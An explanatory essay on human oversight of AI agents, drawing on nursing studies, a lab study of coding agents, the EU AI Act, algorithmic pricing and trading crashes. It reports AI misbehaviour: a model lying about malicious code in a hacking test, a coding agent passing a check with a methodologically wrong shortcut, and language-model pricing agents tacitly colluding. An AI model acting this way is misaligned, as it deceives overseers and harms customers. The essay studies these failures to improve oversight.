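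The researchers fitted a statistical model with two paths from the working environment to safety culture, one direct and one through surveillance. On a standardised scale, the direct link was 0.87. The link from environment to surveillance was 0.26 and the link from surveillance to safety culture was 0.08. The indirect path is the product of these two:

0.26 × 0.08 ≈ 0.02

Surveillance therefore accounted for about 2% of the total association. Connell and colleagues call it a meaningful mechanism, but that description is too strong for such a small share.

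The study is also only weak evidence that surveillance is unimportant. It didn't measure patient survival. Its assessment scores measured how often nurses checked patients, but not what they concluded or whom they called. Most nurses also said they did most of the assessments often or always, so there was little variation to study. The large direct link was between a questionnaire on whether administrators listen to nurses and another on whether management puts safety first. A nurse who dislikes the management would probably give low marks on both.

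Evidence that lighter workloads lead to more surveillance is similarly thin. In *Factors Affecting Nursing Surveillance Activity among Clinical Nurses*, Kim and Cho (2023) surveyed 205 nurses in South Korea, some of them in intensive care. Those with fewer than 1.88 patients each reported more surveillance, but the number of patients was no longer a predictor once the model included the nurses' perceived expertise and the type of hospital. Open communication remained a predictor when the researchers added measures of safety culture. The strongest predictor by far was how important the nurses thought surveillance was, though nurses who call it important may also exaggerate how often they do it.

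### A randomised trial of better assessments

Many wards measure a few vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, and call for help when one is badly abnormal. Liu, Whittam and colleagues (2023) argue that relying on vital signs alone means reacting to decline that is already advanced. Their paper, *The ACCELERATE Plus (assessment and communication excellence for safe patient outcomes) Trial*, describes a planned trial on 24 wards. They want nurses to begin every shift with 16 assessments, including listening to the patient's speech, inspecting wounds and watching how the patient moves.

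Douglas, Alexeev and colleagues had already tested a similar approach in *Transforming nursing assessment in acute hospitals* (2024). They randomly assigned general wards in Australian hospitals either to change how they assessed patients or to carry on as usual. Ten wards in the first group and 19 in the second completed the trial. Nurses on the ten wards agreed on a set of physical assessments to carry out on every patient at the start of every shift, and took part in the doctors' rounds. For six months, each of these wards had a nurse paid two days a week to lead the change.

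The researchers then followed 29,385 admissions. The adjusted rate of calls to the medical emergency team, which comes to the ward when a patient is in danger, was 31% higher on the ten wards, with a 95% interval from 2.5% lower to 77% higher. The researchers had expected fewer calls. The results for unplanned intensive care, resuscitation and unexpected death were too imprecise to show either benefit or harm.

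The average may hide opposite effects in different patients. On the ten wards, the rate of emergency calls was 40% lower among patients with no other long-term illness but higher among those with three or more. Patients with two or more other illnesses had nearly three times the odds of an unplanned move to intensive care. For patients with one other illness or none, the odds of unexpected death were 40% lower (interval 1% to 64%).

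Douglas and colleagues suggest that nurses who notice a problem early can deal with it themselves in a simple case but rightly call for help in a complicated one. This explanation makes sense, and they had planned to compare patients by number of illnesses. But they had predicted fewer calls for everyone and came up with the explanation after seeing the results. If the additional calls had rescued many complicated patients, one would hope to see fewer deaths overall. The estimated odds of unexpected death were 6% lower, with an interval from 40% lower to 46% higher. When Connell and colleagues cite the trial as showing that better assessment can prevent deaths, they leave out how much this depends on the patient.

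The trial also shows how hard it is to measure how well nurses notice that a patient is getting worse. An emergency call can mean that nurses missed the early signs, or that they spotted a danger others would have missed. If a hospital rewarded wards for making fewer calls, staff might hesitate to call.

### A warning score and somebody to call

Early warning scores are meant to make it easier to decide whether to call for help. The nurse gives each vital sign points according to how abnormal it is and adds them up. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a British hospital where the nurse had to report a total of 3 or more to the nurse in charge. At 6, the nurse also had to contact a doctor and the rapid response team, another name for an emergency team. At 9, the senior doctor on call had to be told.

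In *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards in South Africa*, Kyriacos, Jelsma and colleagues (2015) tested a chart of this kind on six surgical wards in Cape Town. They randomly chose three wards to get the chart and two hours of training, then compared the records of 57 patients from each group.

| Patients, out of 57 | Wards with the new chart | Other wards |
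|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate recorded | 27 | 2 |
| All seven signs recorded | 5 | 0 |
| No assistance recorded | 50 | 55 |

The nurses recorded more and scored better on a test of their knowledge, but the difference in how often they responded could easily be due to chance. They left the new chart blank for 21 of the 57 patients, and nobody added up a total score. The hospital also had no emergency team for patients who were deteriorating but had not yet collapsed, and a better chart may do little without such a team for nurses to call.

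An emergency team doesn't solve the whole problem either. Douglas and colleagues say the evidence that such teams reduce deaths is debated. They also worry that when teams respond only to late, severe signs, ward nurses may come to look mainly for those signs. Having a team could then weaken the routine observation that makes rescue less necessary, just as someone approving an AI's actions may take less care because there is supposed to be a backup.

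Subbe and colleagues think more highly of emergency teams but say that most remaining failures happen before the team arrives, because staff don't notice or don't call. In the first year of their study, 755 patients on two wards reached a score of 6 or more, but staff called the team about only 304 patients. Not all of the gap was due to failures, because staff scored patients with chronic lung disease on a different scale and didn't call the team for those receiving palliative care.

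The hospital then installed a system that calculated the score and paged the nurses and the team with updates, such as a rise in a patient's score from 5 to 9. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2. Doctors and nurses gave more patients antibiotics and treatment for breathing difficulties after a call.

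These figures are encouraging, but the study compared one period with another and had no randomly assigned control wards. The researchers had picked the two wards partly because of their high rates of cardiac arrest, which might have fallen anyway. Staff also recorded more decisions not to attempt resuscitation, which can reduce the number of recorded cardiac arrests without saving anyone. Severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell from 21 cases to 1. Earlier antibiotics may have helped, but such a steep fall suggests that something else changed too.

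Automatic warnings can also create alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to alarms because so many are false. If sensors take a reading from each of 30 patients every 15 minutes, they take 2,880 readings a day. If 1% of those readings trigger a false alarm, nurses get about 29 false alarms a day. If there is also one alarm for a patient who is really in danger, 29 of the day's 30 alarms are false. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the warning about the patient in danger.

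The British hospital's emergency team largely avoided this, getting between one and two calls a day from the two wards. Only 278 patients wore wireless sensors, and a new sensor reading triggered a page only if it changed the patient's overall score. A hospital that put sensors on everyone and sent an alert for each abnormal reading might get very different results.

### What to watch when an agent is working

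None of these nursing studies involved AI, so applying them to agents is an inference. The comparison is loose partly because someone who oversees an agent is watching a worker rather than a patient. Patients also don't pursue goals that give them a reason to look healthy, whereas Mythos 5 lied about its malicious code in AISI's hacking test.

The comparison works better if the patient corresponds to whatever the agent is working on. At the start of each day, someone could check how many documents the office manager's shared folder contains, when the last backup succeeded and whether colleagues can still open their files. These facts don't depend on the agent's account of its work. Checking them could reveal a missing safety copy, or two agents undoing each other's filing. Someone would still have to choose what to measure, and people would have to watch the folder for a while to learn what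 is normal for it, whereas the normal range for blood pressure is already known.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. At 4.5 patients per nurse, the level McHugh and colleagues used to describe staffing in Queensland, a company with 2,000 agents would need about 444 people watching at any one time. Most agents' work is far less dangerous than a patient's illness, so they don't need that ratio. But the company would have to use software to decide which agents need attention, and it would then face the same choice between false alarms and late warnings. Its one advantage over a hospital is that it can pause most agents while someone investigates.

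Despite these differences, three requirements seem to carry over: people need the capacity to notice a problem, the authority to escalate it and a response that arrives in time. AISI had the last two, since its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had the job of watching the test. In the Cape Town wards, nurses recorded more warning signs, but patients were not clearly more likely to get help. Claude Code's auto mode can have a similar problem when it runs overnight. In an ordinary session, repeated blocks return the decision to the user, but in an unattended run the agent now carries on without the blocked action, and there may be nobody there to ask why it kept trying.

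Authority matters because the person who notices a patient getting worse is often junior. Liu and colleagues encourage nurses to speak up on doctors' rounds and warn that hierarchy and ward culture affect whether they do. An office worker who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may similarly hesitate if the agent belongs to another department. An employer could let anyone pause an agent and avoid blaming people whose concerns prove mistaken. Frequent needless pauses would delay work, but a pause is usually easier to reverse than a deletion.

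A company could also adapt the failure-to-rescue rate. If its agents wrongly delete 40 files in a year and staff restore 38, the rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%. Tracking both this rate and the number of wrong deletions would show whether the company needs better agents or better recovery. The rate would have the same weakness as the hospital version, because a deletion that nobody notices counts as neither a mistake nor a failure to rescue.

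## A biology laboratory's agents, and the legal duties of builders and employers

Some failures are harder to count than deaths or deleted files because they produce a result that looks correct. Passi and Singh found one in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks such as running an analysis, plotting a graph or updating a file of results. The team wanted to know whether the agents would do the work in a way that scientists would accept, which is a stricter standard than getting the right number.

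Scientists trust a result partly because they can see how someone obtained it, and can repeat or challenge the procedure. An agent works out its procedure as it goes, and may make assumptions or take shortcuts that do not appear in the final answer.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices by when they happen. Steering happens before the agent starts, when the user can limit which folders it opens, cap its computing time or make it ask before certain actions. The user can also explain the task, revise the plan with the agent or break a large job into smaller ones. Monitoring means following the agent's actions as it works, checking interim results and stopping it if necessary. Auditing means examining the result afterwards, along with the record of how the agent produced it.

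This scheme uses both levels of oversight. Limiting which folders an agent can access is environment oversight, while approving an interim result before the agent continues is close to per-action approval. Auditing doesn't block any actions, but it depends on the environment to provide usable records and staff with time to read them.

The laboratory's team disagreed about how much to steer the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for handling the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent little to do but assemble it.

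That is a problem for a test, but a scientist who just wants a correct analysis should be glad to supply the method. Doing so takes work, though. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one added sentence was enough to tell an agent which files it could change. Describing every step that matters in a biological analysis takes much longer, and the scientist has to foresee where the agent might go wrong. In one small experiment at the laboratory, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run because the agent had to process more text.

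### One fly for the whole group

One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averages across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the right answer to pass the automatic check. When the team reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly and used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

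Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 6. An agent that measures only the third fly also gets 6, but it would have reported 10 if it had picked the fifth. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for the next group of flies, and a scientist who had seen the agent get the right answer once would have little reason to expect that.

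Auditing caught this fault, and the check on the output missed it. Per-action approval would probably have missed it too, because the approver would have seen a request to run an analysis script on the right data. A sandbox wouldn't have helped either, since the agent didn't need to leave its folder. The team could make such shortcuts easier to spot by requiring the agent to save the averages for each fly, because a missing file is easier to notice than a missing step in a program. Testing the script on several groups of flies would also make a lucky match less likely.

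### Labels that are one frame late

Ryo also described an error that is harder to see. In another task, the agent had to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Tracking software supplied the position of the leg's tip. The agent had to convert the positions into speeds, smooth out the noise, and label the leg as on the ground below 20 millimetres per second and swinging above that. These labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to line them up with a second file that recorded when the fly walked.

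To check the early steps, Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong and the labels will be worthless. The check takes a few seconds and relies more on knowing how flies walk than on reading code.

Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1, and scientists often use the two together. If an agent passes data from one to the other without adjusting for the difference, every label can shift by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

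Suppose a leg swings from frame 11 to frame 15, but the labels show it swinging from frame 12 to frame 16. There are still five swinging frames, so a check on the total would pass. But the labels for frames 11 and 16 are wrong, and a scientist studying the start of each step would be looking at the wrong moment.

Ryo was describing a known danger, and Passi and Singh don't report that an agent made this mistake in the laboratory. They use Ryo's plot to argue that monitoring should show people a few informative signs instead of everything an agent does. The plot is a good example of such a sign for large errors, such as tracking the wrong leg, but they say it can miss the one-frame shift. The team also examined its agents' results and logs after the runs instead of watching continuously, so the episode suggests what someone monitoring an agent would need to see but doesn't test whether live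 monitoring works.

A more reliable check for this error would be to run the agent's program on a short artificial recording in which the leg starts moving at a known frame, and see whether the label changes one frame late. But someone has to anticipate the problem to run this check, which again takes experience with this kind of data.

### Four conditions, and who takes the blame

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions. Users need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. They need to be able to observe and interpret its steps as well as its output. They need to control its access and the way it works. They also need to be able to intervene in time by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing what it did.

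Intervention depends on the other three. Ryo's team could reject the result based on one fly because they knew the proper method and could see what the agent had done. Someone with the same logs and stop button who didn't know the proper method could still have accepted the figures.

Passi and Singh found that builders of the products they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done. Some builders instead offer the model's own explanation of its steps, but these explanations can be long, incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

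A builder decides what an agent shows its user, and an employer decides how much time the user has to look. Passi and Singh argue that if the agent then fails, the user who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to hold responsible. They use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a failure that other people shaped.

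They want builders to let users click on part of an output and see which steps produced it. Employers should decide in advance what counts as an incident, which should include the use of an improper method. They should also decide who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun. Employers should adopt an agent only if they get access to the relevant logs, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

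The case of the single fly is enough to prove that an agent can pass a check on its output while using an unacceptable method. But Passi and Singh don't report how often this happened in their fieldwork, or compare the three practices on the same set of faults. The laboratory is one of several sites they studied, and its agents were doing test tasks rather than daily research. Its staff were experts whose job was to look for faults, so a busy office would probably catch fewer.

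The argument about blame has the least support from the laboratory, because nobody there was blamed for anything. It rests on earlier research and on how companies describe their products. Passi also co-wrote the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues on approval fatigue, so the agreement between the two works isn't independent confirmation. The argument is still plausible, and giving builders and employers duties of their own is one way to reduce the danger.

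### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and border control, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, so a coding agent in a biology laboratory would usually fall outside these rules.

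The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the duties of makers, whom the Act calls providers. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Between them, the two articles cover all four of Passi and Singh's conditions:

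| Condition | What makers must make possible (Article 14) | What organisations using the system must do (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, and know that people tend to trust its output too much | Choose competent, trained overseers |
| Observation | Overseers can monitor the system, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly | Monitor the system and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months |
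| Control | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Give overseers authority and support, and follow the maker's instructions |
| Intervention | Overseers can bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar | Suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities if the system appears to present a risk |

Articles 14 and 26 mostly require environment oversight. Neither generally requires a person to approve each output, and Article 14 requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. An employer would violate Article 26 by assigning oversight to an untrained clerk who had no authority to use the stop button.

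The duties are vague on the points that matter most to Passi and Singh's argument. Queensland's law set a number of patients per nurse, but Article 26 doesn't say how many cases one overseer may handle or how long each should take. It also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Makers have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness doesn't necessarily make people careful, and neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

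### Later dates and a weaker training duty

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments leave the wording of both articles unchanged.

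Systems already in use or on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system after the rules begin. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The same amendments weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union says the stricter duty didn't suit every company and especially burdened small ones. That may be true, but the change lowers the requirement for knowledge, on which the other conditions depend.

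### Two people for each match

The Act does require people to approve individual decisions in one case, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people from a distance by their physical features, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

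Such a rule makes sense here because a wrong match can seriously harm a person, the reviewers have a specific question to answer, and they can compare two images without reconstructing hours of an agent's work. But the hospitals' experience with double-checking suggests that it will be hard to ensure the reviewers check separately.

The recital, or statement of reasons, behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The operator may have already seen the proposed match and be inclined to believe it. An organisation could reduce this problem by sometimes showing reviewers pairs of images that the system had rejected, without telling them which pairs those were.

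The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Yet a wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26 provides a partial substitute when police search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They generally need permission from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they have to stop the search and delete the data linked to it. The court or authority approves the use of the system but doesn't check each face.

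### Can an overseer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. People often can't do the checking that lawmakers expect of them, but their presence makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Green would instead require institutions to justify using a system at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it.

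*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Green's point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. It adds that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. If a rule had required only that a person click "approve", the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers let through would have counted as overseen.

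The case for human review is that it can protect people whom the system misidentifies. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces says that two people should check a match because an incorrect one can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Suppose an institution wins approval for its system by proving that it is right 99.9% of the time. If the system makes 20,000 identifications a year, about 20 will be wrong. Having proved the system's accuracy beforehand doesn't help those 20 people, but a reviewer who carefully compares the two faces might.

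The two positions can be combined. Green's objection is strongest when nobody has tested how well the reviewers perform, and the defence of review assumes that they catch errors. A law could require both the review and proof that it works, for instance by making institutions plant known wrong matches and report how many their reviewers reject. If the reviewers caught hardly any, the institution would have to improve the review or stop using the system. Some systems would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers, because their purpose is wrong or the people affected have no say in their use. Only Green's demand for a justification addresses those systems.

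### Oversight at three distances

Gaube and colleagues' proposed framework for workable oversight, which grew out of a multidisciplinary seminar in 2025, has at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation. For example, a designer might notice that a model is becoming less accurate and retrain it. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports.

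The systemic layer can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single decision. Suppose a hiring tool considers 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups and shortlists 30 from one and 15 from the other. A recruiter reviewing applications one at a time may find a plausible reason for every rejection. The disparity is visible only when someone counts the results by group. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor over days or weeks.

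Real-time oversight includes approving individual actions, watching the AI, and interrupting it. The other two layers are mostly environment oversight, although retraining changes the AI itself. The framework is a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues list many open questions about when oversight works. The framework is most useful for finding gaps. For example, the laboratory had people who compared results across many runs, but a company that gives each employee an agent and an approval button may have nobody doing this.

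Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 drew a similar conclusion about agents in particular. As agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can't approve each step, so they should make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The group also supported relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

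Requiring approval at set points makes sense because few of an agent's actions are irreversible, but relaxing approval as an agent proves itself is riskier. Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. An agent's record may also be misleading. The agent that measured one fly passed its test, and a company that judged agents only by their final answers would have seen that run as a reason to trust it more. Before relaxing approval, someone should audit a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures. They should repeat the audit when the model changes, since one model's good record is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

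## Harm from many traders and pricing programs acting together

A company can audit every run of its own agents and still miss harm caused by their interactions with other people's agents. Economists and financial regulators faced this problem before AI agents existed, because sellers and traders constantly respond to one another and have long used software to automate much of this. In the cases below, a sensible approver would have allowed nearly every individual action.

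### Petrol prices in Germany

Competing sellers normally keep prices down by undercutting each other. If they agree to stop, they form an illegal cartel. But they can get the same result without an agreement if each learns that its rivals will quickly match any price cut, so cutting gains nothing. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is a form of emergent harm because customers pay more even though each seller has only responded to its rivals' prices.

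Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this among German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from past results became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

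Stations that buy such software may also have better managers, who would raise profits anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used this share because a brand's headquarters can help pay for the software but knows little about conditions at one station. By this estimate, the software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%.

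Adopting the software raised margins much more at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. Better demand forecasting could also raise margins, but it should help stations without local competitors just as much.

An earlier draft with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on markets with two stations. Average margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or roughly 38%, when both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted it. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, though no more likely to match an increase. The draft used three signs of adoption and counted about 30% of stations as users, so its figures differ somewhat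 from the final ones.

A manager approving one station's prices would often have seen a request to match a cheaper rival, which looks like healthy competition. Approving the software itself would have worked no better, because nothing unusual was visible for the first year.

The researchers never observed the software directly, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. If a brand's headquarters introduced another pricing policy at the same time as the software, the researchers would have attributed that policy's effect to the software. But another policy would not easily explain why margins rose only when the local rival adopted the software too.

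A government rule may also have made matters worse. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, which passes them on to apps and websites. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest petrol, but the same data let pricing programs detect every rival's price cut immediately. The study covers only 2016 to 2018, after the rule took effect, so it can't show how much the rule contributed. Still, the possibility that it did is a reason to judge environment oversight by its measured effects as well as its aims.

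### Two sellers and one price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for how customers choose between two sellers. With the settings from their main experiment, seller A's sales are

q = 100 × e^((2 − a)/μ) ÷ (e^((2 − a)/μ) + e^((2 − b)/μ) + 1)

where a and b are the two sellers' prices. The number μ measures how attached customers are to one product for reasons other than price, so a low μ means that they switch easily. Each unit costs $1 to supply. With μ = 0.25, as in the experiment, the formula gives these results:

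| A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 47 | 47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 37 | 37 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 62 | 22 | $41 | $20 |
| $1.66 | $1.66 | 44 | 44 | $29 | $29 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single company that owned both sellers would charge about $1.92. If both charge $1.92 and A cuts to $1.66, A earns an extra $7 in the first round. Once B matches the cut, A earns $5 less per round than it did when both charged $1.92. If each seller expects the other to match a cut quickly, both keep charging $1.92.

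Suppose an approver at A sees a request to charge $1.92 for something that costs $1. If μ is 0.25, that is the monopoly price. But if customers are more attached to their usual seller and μ is 0.6, the same formula makes $1.92 the competitive price. The approver can't tell from the request which it is. Seeing that B also charges $1.92 doesn't help, because the two prices would match either way. The approver also works for A and has little reason to refuse a profitable price.

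Someone with sales figures from the whole market could estimate μ from how customers moved when the two prices differed, and then calculate the competitive price. A price of $1.80 in the first market would be 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If sales figures are secret, an investigator can still compare margins before and after both sellers adopted the software, or measure how quickly each seller matches the other's price cuts, as the German study did. None of these measures proves collusion, but a reviewer couldn't calculate any of them from a single price request.

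### Language models that set prices

Earlier experiments had shown that simpler learning programs could learn to set high prices, but only after long and costly training. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would do so without that training. Two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that the rival was a program.

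The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to explore and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices settled above the competitive level with both instructions. They were higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The agents sometimes charged more than a monopolist would.

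Reviewing the instructions would therefore not have protected customers, since a lawyer could read both and find nothing improper. Asking the model doesn't help either, because ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

It is less clear why prices stayed high. One explanation is that each agent kept its price high to avoid a price war. To test this, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Such sentences therefore have a modest effect on prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

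Retaliation explains the agents' high prices better under one instruction than the other. Under the first, a $1 price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next round. Under the second, the response was only about 2 cents, barely distinguishable from zero. Prices were still above the competitive level, so retaliation can hardly be the main reason. Some of these agents may not have discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Customers lose in either case, but encouraging agents to explore would help only if the cause is ignorance.

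The experiment used a simple market, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, with random noise, and with sellers that use different pricing programs in the August 2026 version of their paper. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where the competing language models differ.

Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. This behaviour is worse but easier to oversee. An alert approver could block a message that proposes a common price, since the message is itself a violation, but two agents that only watch each other's prices never send one.

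### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock traders can cause emergent harm much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The two federal regulators of shares and futures published a joint report that September, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

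That target created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If fast trading firms then passed those contracts back and forth and volume rose to 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, even though nobody wanted more contracts than before. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

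In 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. Standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares recovered more slowly. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from orders by ordinary investors, including automatic instructions to sell if a price fell too far. Such an instruction is sensible for one investor, but when many investors give it, each sale can trigger the next.

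Someone approving the mutual fund's orders one at a time would have seen a series of ordinary sales. Approval had the best chance of helping if it covered the whole plan, because the approver might have objected that the plan had no price limit. Even then, the approver would have needed to foresee how other firms' programs would respond.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast trading firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. When few offers were left at a given price, these firms took them before slower traders could, which pushed the price further. The official report's account is compatible with this, but it drew partly on an early version of the same research, so it does not independently confirm their conclusion.

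### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. Knight had stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the function that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the feature again. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so on the eighth server that signal switched Power Peg back on, and it kept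 sending smaller orders after the customer's order was complete.

Customers had placed 212 orders. The faulty server sent millions of orders, which led to over four million trades averaging about 100 shares each. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Approving the orders one by one would not have helped, even if a person could have done it fast enough, because each looked like a normal small trade. One firm caused this, so it resembles the invoice agent's cumulative violation more than an emergent harm, although Knight's trades also moved the prices that other investors paid.

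Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in under a second if the position had grown at a steady rate. However, the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

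### Checks on orders and checks on the market

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the crash. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to run automatic checks before sending an order. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they must reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. According to SEC staff guidance, they must also block orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset total credit or capital limit.

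The first kind of check is per-action approval by a program. The total limit differs because it can block an order that is harmless by itself. It would have stopped Knight early. Trading at an even pace, Knight would have reached even a $200 million limit, a hundred times the one on the account, in less than a minute and a half.

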